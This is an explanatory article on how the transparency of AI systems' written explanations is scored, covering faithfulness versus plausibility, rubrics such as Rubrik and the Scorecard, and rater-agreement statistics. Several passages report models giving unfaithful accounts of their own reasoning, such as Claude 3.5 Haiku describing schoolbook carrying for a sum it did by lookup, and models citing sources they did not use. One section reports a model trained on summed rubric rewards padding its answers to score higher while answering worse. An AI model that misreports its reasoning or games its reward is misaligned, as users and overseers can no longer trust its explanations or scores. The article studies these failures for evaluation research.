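# Measuring how transparent the written explanations of AI systems are

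## What does it mean for an AI system's explanation to be transparent?

Many AI systems explain their outputs in ordinary prose. For example, a chatbot may suggest a diagnosis and describe the symptoms that point to it, or a lender's software may reject an application and list the grounds. Developers, researchers and auditors score these natural-language explanations for transparency, but they use the word "transparent" for several different qualities. One scorer may mean that readers understand the explanation, while another may mean that it accurately describes the system. The same explanation can score well on one of these qualities and badly on the other.

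*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional vocabulary of the wider field, explainable AI (XAI). A model is interpretable if people can understand its workings directly, as they can with a small decision tree. A deep neural network is too complex for that, so someone has to apply a further method to explain why it produced a given output, which the field calls explainability. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are also too complex to understand directly, but they can write explanations themselves.

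In an invented case, adapted from an illustration in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the record of a 62-year-old man and judges that he has heart disease. It explains, "He reports chest pain and his cholesterol is high, and both are signs of heart disease." A researcher changes only the age in the record, to 41, and the model now answers that the man does not have heart disease. One reversal could be noise, since language models sometimes answer the same question differently on two runs, and even removing a comma can change an output (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*). But if the researcher repeats both questions many times and the reversal holds, then the model's answer depended on the man's age, which the explanation doesn't mention.

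### Who wrote the text, and when

The heart-disease explanation is a self-explanation, meaning that the model that gave the answer also wrote the reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such reasons come from introspection. They argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. Mayne and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. They showed observer models the explanations of 18 language models and had them predict how each model would answer a slightly altered question. A model's own explanation improved the predictions more than one that a different model had written for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Both sides can be right if models have real but incomplete self-knowledge. The same experiment suggests this, since 5 to 15% of the self-explanations led every observer to the wrong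 prediction.

Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Because these steps come before the answer, they may be part of how the model reached it, which an explanation written afterwards cannot be. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that this possibility is not enough, and that a chain of thought needs separate checks before anyone treats it as an explanation. The steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on them, and they must disclose every critical cause. Barez and colleagues also want the reasoning to be sound, but less strictly, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Many researchers skip these checks. Barez and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and they estimate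 that 21.7% rest their methods or safety claims on the written reasoning being a true account. In medical AI, 14 of 35 papers did so.

A text can also report the result of a separate explanation method. Suppose the hospital uses a conventional statistical model that outputs a probability. The common method SHAP splits that output into a baseline and a contribution from each input, which add up exactly to the output. In invented numbers, a baseline of 0.40, plus 0.20 for age, 0.10 for chest pain and 0.05 for cholesterol, gives 0.75. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes what usually happens next. Software ranks the contributions by size and puts the largest into a prompt, and a language model turns them into a short story of cause and effect. The story may be wrong because the SHAP values describe the statistical model poorly, or because the language model describes the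 SHAP values poorly. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models used this way omit things, over-interpret and invent causal claims. Anyone who has the SHAP values can easily catch the language model's errors, such as a story about chest pain and cholesterol that leaves out age, the largest contribution, but a self-explanation comes with no such numbers to check it against.

### The qualities behind the word

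People who score explanations usually have one or more of five qualities in mind.

| Quality | Question | The heart-disease explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | How easily does the intended reader understand the text? | High: one short sentence in familiar words |
| Plausibility | How convincing does the text seem, whether or not it is true of the system? | High: both reasons are well-known warning signs |
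| Faithfulness | How accurately does the text report what determined the output? | Poor: it leaves out age, which reverses the answer |
| Traceability | How far can a reader follow each claim back to an input, a source or a logged step? | Mixed: both symptoms are in the record, but nothing there confirms that they drove the answer |
| Error verifiability | How well does the text let a reader tell a correct answer from a wrong one? | Doubtful: the same sentence could accompany a wrong diagnosis |

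In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for separating plausibility from faithfulness. One of their examples is a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It will produce convincing explanations of another model's decision, with no guarantee that they match how the model decided. They thought explanations that are plausible but unfaithful might be the worst combination. For example, a judge might see a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake the accompanying reasons for the program's real ones.

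Barez and colleagues describe a harmless real case in which researchers traced the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, as it added 36 and 59. They found that the model got the answer partly by a kind of lookup ("something near 36" plus "something near 60"). When they asked how it had got the answer, its explanation described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying.

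An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If the heart-disease model had written "He has heart disease because he is 62", it would have disclosed the factor that reversed its answer, but a cardiologist would have found the reason weak.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation only approximates the reasoning behind an output and always loses some of it. In the example, the age test proves that the explanation left something out, but chest pain and cholesterol may well have had some influence too. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers estimate faithfulness through indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

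Being convincing does not make an explanation likely to be false. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines an unusual kind of self-explanation, in which the model edits the input to change its own answer. With each doubling of model size, the share of edits that changed the answer rose by about 12 percentage points. The larger models' edits also overlapped more with the reasons people gave, so faithfulness and similarity to human reasoning rose together in this study.

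A careful reader can check traceability unaided only up to a point. Anyone with the patient's record can confirm the chest pain and the cholesterol, but the record cannot show whether the model relied on them. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for AI agents, which search, call tools and store notes on the way to an answer. They write that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false note in memory can cause an action without providing any support for it.

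The reverse also happens when a source supports an answer that the model did not take from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, called a citation correct if the source supports the sentence, and faithful if the model used the source. They found that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a tighter control. They let a model answer from five retrieved passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and ran it again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. On the second run it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still available. The model cited the altered passage for 9 to 15% of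 claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia text, and for 3% on a set from the wider web. It had only 7 billion parameters, so these rates may not carry over to the largest systems.

Error verifiability measures how well people can judge whether an answer is correct when they see its explanation, so it concerns the answer more than the system. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) have raters judge each answer first on its own and then with the explanation. They sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether raters could judge it correctly on its own, and average the raters' accuracy with the explanation across the groups, weighting each equally. Without equal weights, a rater who believed every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time would score 0.9. With them, guessing scores 0.5. Across seven models, the most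 accurate ones tended to score among the lowest, mostly because raters were worse at judging those models' wrong answers.

One explanation is therefore not enough to establish error verifiability. For the heart-disease model, one would have to read its explanations for patients it diagnoses wrongly. If it gives chest pain and cholesterol as reasons for them too, the explanation doesn't help a reader tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. An explanation can also help readers spot errors without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting errors, even though every highlight would misreport what the system had relied on.

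High ratings for an explanation's prose are weak evidence that it will help anyone. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested SHAP-based prose of a type that had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility. They gave it to language models for five tasks about forecasts of household electricity use, and it improved accuracy on none. When the models had to estimate the size of a forecast's error, they were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and performance figures, and 39.2% with the prose added, a difference within the noise. People may respond differently. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which general users found SHAP stories more convincing than the raw output in 93% of cases, and their objective understanding of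 the model also tended to improve.

### Transparent to whom

Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FACETS*, hold that transparency is always "for someone". For example, an engineer can read a model's raw word-by-word probabilities in a terminal, but a compliance officer who must certify that the model does not invent medical claims cannot use them.

The patient in the example can follow the explanation, and it may be all he wants. His clinician can follow it too, but it gives her very little basis for accepting or rejecting the diagnosis. For the developer, the most important fact about the explanation is that it omits age, which reading it will not reveal. An auditor looking for age discrimination would be wrongly reassured. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson where a doctor sees flawed reasoning.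 A plausibility score therefore means little without a description of the raters.

Official definitions take the audience into account. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the best-known one for NIST, the US standards and measurement agency:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
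- **Meaningful:** the intended readers can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why or how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough.

The requirement to give an explanation sets no standard of quality, so the heart-disease model meets it simply by writing something. Its sentence is meaningful to most readers but fails on explanation accuracy. Phillips and colleagues rightly separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, since the man may well have heart disease even though the explanation is inaccurate. They also expect a tension between explanation accuracy and meaningfulness, because a full account of a system's processing can confuse a lay reader, while a short one cannot describe the system completely. In the table's terms, "meaningful"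 roughly corresponds to comprehensibility and "explanation accuracy" to faithfulness. None of the four principles corresponds to plausibility, which seems right for a standard, since explanations should not be required to persuade the reader.

Other official texts are looser. ISO (2025), the international standards body, organises its specification on explainability around the objectives of stakeholders such as academia, industry and policy makers. Recital 27 of the European Union's AI Act, quoted in the commentary *Transparency Obligations*, ties transparency to "appropriate traceability and explainability". The Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) entitles people seriously affected by certain high-risk systems to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision. A recipient could easily find a plausible but unfaithful explanation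 clear and meaningful.

### Agreement between scores

A score should be reliable, meaning consistent across raters, repetitions or items. It should also be valid, meaning that evidence supports reading it as a measure of the quality it is named after. Suppose ten clinicians all rate the heart-disease explanation 5 out of 5 for faithfulness. Their ratings agree perfectly but are wrong, because clinicians cannot see what the model relied on and have instead rated how convincing the reasons sound. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement to measure faithfulness at all. The age test exposes the problem, which adding more raters would not do.

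The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label, and it runs high whenever one label is common. Let two raters label 100 explanations. Both say "transparent" on 80 and both say "not transparent" on 5. On 8 only the first rater says "transparent", and on 7 only the second does. Raw agreement is 0.85. But the first rater said "transparent" 88 times and the second 87 times, and two people who handed out labels at those rates without reading a word would often match. They would both say "transparent" with probability 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.766, and both "not transparent" with probability 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.016, which makes 0.781 by chance alone (before rounding). Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

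$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.781}{1 - 0.781} \approx 0.31$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The low value reflects a real weakness, because the raters agreed on only 5 of the 20 explanations that at least one of them called "not transparent". But kappa also depends on the mix of labels. With 45 joint "transparent" labels, 40 joint "not transparent" labels and the same 15 disagreements, kappa would be 0.70, so it is worth asking for the counts.

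Zhu and colleagues used kappa to check whether language models could replace human raters of mathematics answers. When the models judged answers alone, without reasoning first, their kappa with people was 0.065, barely above chance. It rose to 0.481 when they could reason first, and to 0.501 when they judged without reasoning first but were given the explanation.

Researchers often want to know whether two raters' graded scores put explanations in the same order. A rank correlation measures how closely the two orders agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $n$ is the number of items and $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. If one rater ranks five explanations 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ is 0.8. Kendall's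 version compares pairs of items. For the same rankings it gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, because the raters order 8 of the 10 pairs the same way and 2 the opposite way.

Neither coefficient reflects how high the scores are. A judge model (a language model that scores explanations in place of a person) could score every explanation one point higher than clinicians do and still have a perfect rank correlation with their scores. A hospital that used this model and accepted every explanation scoring 4 or more would accept all those that the clinicians scored 3.

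## How does a scoring rubric turn an explanation into a score?

A rubric is a set of criteria with instructions for turning judgements on them into a score, like those teachers have long used to grade essays. A hospital that accepts every explanation scoring 4 or more, for instance, needs a rubric to define what earns a 4. In an analytic rubric the scorer judges each criterion separately, and in a holistic one the scorer gives one overall judgement. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* that holistic scoring is faster but less informative. For example, a developer who learns only that an explanation earned a 2 doesn't know what to fix.

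### Criteria, levels and examples

People who rate natural-language explanations commonly judge fluency, clarity, coherence, informativeness, factual correctness, redundancy and helpfulness, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. But the name of a criterion does not reliably show what scorers check. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommender systems, defines the "faithfulness" of an explanation as accurately reflecting the reasons for the recommendation, but its automated check compares the explanation's claims with the known properties of the item. Suppose a shop's software recommends a kettle because the shop earns most on it, but explains that the kettle is quiet. If the kettle is quiet, the explanation passes the check even though it doesn't give the real reason for the recommendation.

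A rubric also needs quality levels, which can be yes and no or a graded scale. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) describes each step of a five-point accuracy scale for explanations of electricity forecasts. A 5 means that all the information in the text is accurate, a 4 allows minor slips in non-critical details, a 3 allows some factual errors if the main message is preserved, and a 1 means the text contains major fabrications. The descriptions help, but scorers still have to decide which details are critical. And because the scale covers only the information in the text, an explanation that leaves out the most important factor can earn a 5.

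Examples of texts that pass and fail make criteria less open to interpretation. Trying the criteria on real texts before using them also helps. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, told a language model to write criteria that fit the task, separate good responses from bad and lead different judges to the same verdict, but the instruction made little difference. Choosing among draft criteria by how they performed on six sample responses worked better, but 18% of the criteria chosen this way no longer fitted the task, so they filtered out such criteria before choosing. With both steps, judge models picked the better of two responses only 49.9% of the time, up from 48.1%.

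### Rubrik, step by step

In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) designed a rubric called Rubrik for explanations of any choice among options, whether written by a person or a language model. They wanted it to be simple enough for anyone to use. They settled for yes/no judgements because they thought a valid graded scale would take considerably more research. Evaluators see the rubric, but the writers of the explanations do not.

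Rubrik sorts explanations into three nested types. A commentary states a choice and a reason for it, a justification adds evidence, and an argument adds language meant to persuade. Each type has required parts, called components, and qualities that make it good, called dimensions. The evaluator first settles what the task is, who the readers are and what the explanation is for, and then works through these steps:

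1. **Action and reason.** Does the text state the choice, and does it say why? If either is missing, the label is "none" and scoring stops.
2. **Six dimensions of a commentary.** Is the text grammatical, in suitable words, cohesive (with connecting words such as "therefore"), concise, appropriate to the context and coherent? One "no" makes it a bad commentary, and scoring stops.
3. **Evidence.** Does the text give something concrete, from the question or from general knowledge? If not, it is a good commentary, and scoring stops.
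4. **Plausibility.** Does the evidence fit human reasoning? If not, the text is a bad justification, and scoring stops.
5. **Affective appeals or qualifiers.** Does the text use emotional language, or words such as "undeniably" and "presumably"? If not, it is a good justification, and scoring stops.
6. **Stance clarity.** Is the writer's attitude clear? The answer separates a good argument from a bad one.

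The types are not ranked by quality. An argument adds persuasion to a justification, and a hospital may well prefer explanations without persuasion.

The heart-disease explanation from the previous section passes Rubrik's first step if we add "The answer is heart disease because" to the front, so that it states the choice. It is grammatical, short and coherent, and it gives two plausible findings from the record as evidence. It also uses no emotional language or qualifiers, so it counts as a good justification. But it leaves out the patient's age, which reversed the answer, and none of Rubrik's questions would reveal that omission.

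Galvan-Sosa and colleagues made this exclusion on purpose. They collected 26 qualities from the literature, included seven in the rubric and coined an eighth, stance clarity. They dropped transparency, fidelity, consistency and interpretability because these concern the internal workings of AI models, which made them too specific for a general-purpose rubric. Faithfulness was also on their list but is not in the rubric. Leaving these qualities out makes sense for a rubric that also has to score explanations written by people. They also state that Rubrik is not meant to establish whether an explanation is true.

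Rubrik mainly measures comprehensibility and plausibility, with a little traceability. Grammar, cohesion and coherence affect how easily a reader follows the text. Texts score higher on the evidence component if they point to something concrete, but general knowledge counts as evidence, so a reader cannot always trace it back to the input. Rubrik does not cover error verifiability, and model evaluators are instructed to ignore whether the answer is correct.

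### The test on CUBE

To test the rubric, called Rubrik, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues built CUBE, a collection of 26,420 explanations by seven people and six language models. The people and models chose the most likely continuation of a short text, named logical fallacies, answered reading-comprehension questions and graded essays by learners of English, and explained each choice. Two expert evaluators used the rubric to score 920 of the explanations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the same 920 and another 4,140 that the experts did not score.

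The two experts' agreement averaged 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the components and dimensions, measured with a metric that Galvan-Sosa and colleagues devised. Ordinary kappa counts any two different labels as a complete disagreement, but a justification contains everything in a commentary, so their metric gives partial credit. The evaluators get 67% credit if one says "commentary" and the other "justification", and 50% if one says "commentary" and the other "argument".

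Partial credit is reasonable, but the metric doesn't correct for chance, so 0.86 can't be compared with a kappa from another study. The published label counts allow a rough correction. One expert labelled 293 explanations commentaries, 406 justifications and 221 arguments. The other labelled 264, 229 and 422, and put 5 under "none". These counts mean the experts disagreed on the type of at least 206 of the 920 explanations. If both had assigned labels at random at these rates, and "justification" against "argument" earns 75% credit, as the same rule implies, they would have scored about 0.75 on the custom metric. The agreement beyond chance is then (0.86 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75), or a little over 0.4. This estimate pools the four tasks, and separate calculations for each could differ, but 0.86 clearly makes the rubric look more reliable than it is.

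Galvan-Sosa and colleagues ran into the problem when choosing a model as third evaluator. Command R+ labelled 894 of the 920 explanations as justifications, yet still scored 0.831 for agreement with the experts on type. They added a second metric that penalises giving everything the same label. GPT-4o scored highest on this metric, at 0.476, and Command R+ scored lowest. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, sets a better condition for using a model as a grader. The model's chance-corrected agreement with the experts' majority verdict must be at least as high as the experts' average agreement with one another.

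The evaluators judged few explanations bad, and most of the bad ones were commentaries. Bad commentaries written by models nearly always failed on conciseness, with 97% doing so for the openly available models and 99% for the closed ones. Failures on grammar, word choice and cohesion were rare. Bad commentaries written by people failed mostly on coherence.

Rubrik's definition of conciseness also excludes sentences that repeat information from the question, so language models need to do more than write less. In one of the published examples, someone tries to make a boy called Luke eat his dinner by mentioning starving children. The explanation that failed describes the dinner and the children and then identifies an appeal to emotion. The one that passed says only that the reason given to Luke is subjective and has nothing to do with his taste or any benefit to him. The failed explanation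 is better for traceability because a reader can match it to the question. Rubrik's evidence component also rewards details from the question, but Rubrik doesn't assess evidence in an explanation that fails on conciseness.

Scorers also disagree about whether an explanation is brief enough. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared a judge model's labels with those of 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The labels matched in 74 to 88% of cases on whether the explanation covered the cause and how to act on it, but in only about 58% on whether it was brief enough. The people also disagreed more with one another about brevity.

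### Scoring by the depth of the question

The Scorecard in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) instead ranks explanations by how deeply they support users trying to work out how a system behaves. Each of its seven levels corresponds to a question an explanation can answer. The examples below are invented.

| Level | Question | Example for the heart-disease model |
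|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What did it look at? | A list: age, chest pain, cholesterol |
| 2. Successes | What does it get right? | A similar patient whom it diagnosed correctly |
| 3. Failures | What does it get wrong? | A patient whom it diagnosed wrongly |
| 4. Reasoning | How does it decide? | "Over 55 with chest pain means heart disease" |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why does it get those cases wrong? | "It relies on age, so it misses younger patients" |
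| 6. Exploration | What would change the answer? | "At 41, he would not have the diagnosis" |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | How can the system and the user improve? | A clinician corrects the explanation, and the system adapts |

An explanation's score on the Scorecard is the highest level that any part of it reaches, even if it doesn't cover the levels below. In Rubrik, an evaluator stops at the first failure. For example, a badly written explanation that tells the patient what would change his diagnosis reaches level 6 on the Scorecard but is a bad commentary in Rubrik.

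An explanation that showed the role of age would reach level 6, so the Scorecard gives credit for a kind of explanation that Rubrik does not cover. But raters do not check accuracy. The statement "With normal cholesterol, he would not have the diagnosis" would also earn a 6, even if changing the cholesterol made no difference. The levels are also only ranks. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a system at level 6 is not twice as explanatory as one at level 3, which rules out averaging the scores.

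Two raters first applied the Scorecard to 34 systems described in research articles and agreed on only about half. After they discussed their ratings, added a third rater and changed the definitions, agreement between pairs of raters rose to between 70 and 87%. A last discussion settled the remaining disagreements. The final consensus is little evidence of reliability, because the raters revised the scale on the same systems they were scoring. Testing reliability would require new raters to apply the finished version to new systems.

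Short prose explanations like the heart-disease one seem especially hard to score. The raters gave level 1 to a program's explanation that an organ was the bladder because it was stretched and lay below the right kidney. They gave level 4 to a self-driving car's explanation that it was slowing because it was approaching an intersection and the light was red. Both explanations give a conclusion and the features behind it. The raters treated the car's sentences as decision rules, but the bladder sentence seems to be one too. Based on these ratings, the heart-disease explanation could score 1 or 4.

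### Gates and sums

Most rubrics with several criteria have neither Rubrik's stops nor the Scorecard's levels. Scorers add up points instead. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, write the usual formula as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i > 0} p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the text meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Faults carry negative points. Dhole and colleagues object that the formula treats every criterion as independent of the others, so it has no room for prerequisites or overrides. Their example is a patient with a penicillin allergy, whose case should trigger its own set of checks, including a penalty for recommending amoxicillin without a warning.

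The alternative is a gate, a criterion that a text must meet before anything else counts. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test for AI agents, uses a gate for programs that control a milling machine. A program that fails the collision check scores 0, even if the finished shape would closely match the target.

An invented ten-point rubric can show how the choice affects the heart-disease case. The smooth explanation is the original one about chest pain and cholesterol. The clumsy one reads, "He 62 so heart disease, plus chest pain, plus cholesterol high, so he got heart disease."

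| Criterion | Points available | Smooth, omits age | Clumsy, names age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wording suits a clinic | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Coherent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Concise | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Plausible reasons | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Names every input known to have reversed the answer | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Score as a weighted sum | | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Score with a gate on the last criterion | | 0 | 0.50 |

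When the criterion scores are added, good style more than makes up for the missing cause, and the smooth but misleading explanation scores much higher than the clumsy one. Changing the weights helps little. The smooth explanation earns all the points on the other criteria and the clumsy one earns three-eighths of them, so the last criterion would need more than 5/13 of the total weight, about 38%, to reverse the order. Even at that weight, the smooth explanation would score about 0.6.

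*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which grades code written by AI agents, uses a compromise called a blocker, which caps the score of a failing text, for example at 0.60, instead of setting it to zero. A cap of 0.60 would still leave the smooth explanation ahead of the clumsy one, so the cap has to be lower than the score of any text we would rather accept. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adapts the gate to graded criteria. The score drops to zero if a text fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so an explanation that mentioned age in passing could keep its points.

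Rubrics often take away few points for failing an essential criterion. Aich and colleagues calculate the share of the score that a response can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. This share is 0.80 in the table above, and it averaged 0.95 across 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and computing tasks. Of the 48 rubrics whose weights they could compare with a ranking of importance, 10 tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. However, a language model playing five expert personas judged importance, so some of those 10 may reflect the model's poor judgement rather than the experts'.

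The best evidence that summing criteria does damage comes from training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model to give medical advice, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. The model's score on the kind of rubric it had trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Using identically worded training criteria, but in groups that counted only if the answer met every criterion in the group, recovered about a third of the loss.

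A further experiment measured how edits to answers from before the training changed the reward. When the criteria were summed, naming one more concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Grouping the criteria stopped this padding from raising the reward, but deleting the recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8. Adding a clause to each group stating what would void it increased that penalty, but only to 2.2 points. A single judgement of the whole list also recovered nearly 40% of the training loss, which is a point in favour of holistic scoring.

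Qian and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They kept the criteria fixed and changed only the weights and the grouping of the sum, and accuracy at picking the better of two responses changed by less than two percentage points. They did not test a gate. Their responses also came from models that had not trained against the rubric, so there was little reason to expect padding. How judgements are combined probably matters most when a developer uses the score to train or select a system. Neither study scored explanations, but a developer who used the sum in the table to reward a model for its explanations would be rewarding mostly style.

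Gates can magnify scorers' mistakes. If an evaluator wrongly says "no" to one in ten good texts on each of Rubrik's six commentary dimensions, and these mistakes are independent, a faultless commentary would pass all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Under an equally weighted sum, the same mistakes would lower its score by 10% on average. It therefore makes sense to use few gates, and only for criteria that scorers can judge reliably. Scorers can judge the last criterion in the table only because a researcher ran the age test first.

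A scorer can also report two numbers. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, reports the weighted share of items that a response meets and a strict score that is 1 only if the response meets every item. Without a gate, the smooth explanation would get a weighted share of 0.80 and a strict score of 0, and a developer who saw both would know to look for the missing item.

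## What do people's ratings show, and what do their decisions show?

Rubrics work best with scorers who have time to learn them. To learn what ordinary readers think of an explanation, many researchers ask them to rate their agreement with a statement such as "I understand the reasoning behind the agent's suggestion." Others show people the explanation, ask them to make a decision, such as whether to accept the system's answer, and count how often they decide correctly. In several experiments, the explanations that people rated highly were not the ones that helped them decide.

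### One question or many

A single question takes a few seconds, so people can answer it after every explanation. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, did this in a study where 286 people answered everyday multiple-choice questions with help from a virtual agent. One group saw only the agent's suggested answers. Seven other groups also saw an explanation, such as a sentence naming the most relevant fact, a flow chart or a table of probabilities. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

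Participants rated how well they understood the agent's reasoning and how much they agreed with its suggestion. Those who reported understanding more also tended to agree more (a correlation of 0.79), but they were only slightly more likely to choose the right answer (a correlation of 0.13).

Presentation made a large difference too. One group saw a table with a probability for each answer, such as 85%, 10%, 5% and 0%. Another group saw a sentence such as "85% of experts agreed on this answer". Understanding averaged 65 for the sentence and 35 for the table, although the sentence contained less information and neither described how the agent had chosen. Silva and colleagues suspect that readers of the sentence imagined the agent following the experts. They put these results in an appendix because single questions can lead to premature conclusions.

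A questionnaire with several items depends less on any single answer. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) published the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which has eight statements that users rate from 1 to 5. The statements cover whether users understand how the system works, and whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete, useful for their goals, and clear about how to use the system, how accurate it is and when to trust it. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how well users *feel* they understand the system, and they recommend separate tests of what users actually understand.

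At a meeting of explainable-AI researchers, 35 people judged which of nine candidate statements for the scale were essential or useful. Many found the statement "contains irrelevant details" confusing, and it is not in the final scale. It was also the only statement where agreeing was a criticism of the explanation. Without it, someone who strongly agrees with every statement gives the explanation full marks.

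Hoffman and colleagues then had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The bad ones were sparse, with irrelevant details and some incorrect statements. The good ones scored higher, but with so few raters the difference was only marginally significant. The scale can probably pick out crude faults, but the test did not pair true explanations with equally polished false ones, so it does not show whether the scale can tell them apart. Silva and colleagues also object that experts in explainable AI shaped the scale, although the people who need explanations are often untrained users.

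### What internal consistency establishes

The usual evidence that a questionnaire is reliable is Cronbach's alpha. It measures internal consistency, which is how far people's answers to the different items rise and fall together. If the answers to every item are equally spread out, the formula is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

where $k$ is the number of items and $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation between pairs of them. Researchers commonly accept values above 0.7. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for their scale. They also report an average correlation between items of 0.71, which for eight items would give an alpha of about 0.95, so one of the two figures is probably mislabelled.

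A high alpha means that a person's total does not depend much on how they happened to read one item. It does not mean that different people agree about an explanation, or that the items measure a single quality. For example, a questionnaire might have five items about grammar and five about trust, with a correlation of 0.7 between items in the same group and zero between items in different groups. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is then 0.31 and alpha is 0.82, though the questionnaire measures two unrelated things. Adding items also raises alpha. With an average correlation of 0.49, five items have an alpha of 0.83 and ten have an alpha of 0.91.

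The questionnaire of Silva and colleagues shows how much can depend on the name. They started with 30 statements about explanations and ran a factor analysis, a method that finds groups of items whose answers go together. Fourteen statements survived, in three groups, which the researchers interpreted as transparency (alpha 0.83), usability (0.82) and simulatability (0.81). The "transparency" group consists of these five:

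- I had trouble using the explanations to answer the question.
- I believe that the explanations would not help most people to answer the question.
- Most people would not be able to apply the agent's explanations to the questions.
- I would not understand how to apply the explanations to new questions.
- The explanations were not relevant for the questions I was given.

These five statements ask whether the explanations were useful, and none concerns how the agent reached its answer. "I am able to follow the agent's decision-making process step-by-step" is much closer to what most people mean by transparency, but it was placed under simulatability. All five statements are also worded negatively, while the other nine in the short questionnaire are worded positively. People who read quickly, or who tend to agree with any statement, will answer the negative ones alike regardless of their content.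 The factor may therefore reflect the wording as much as any quality of the explanations, and alpha would be 0.83 whichever it reflects. Silva and colleagues leave the validation of the short version to future work.

The scores from the group that saw no explanations are another reason to be cautious about ratings. These people also filled in the full questionnaire, with statements such as "The explanations were detailed enough for me to understand", and their scores averaged 158 out of 210. Of the seven kinds of explanation, only the counterfactual kind scored significantly higher, with an average of 177. Counterfactual explanations describe how the scenario would have to change for another answer to be more likely.

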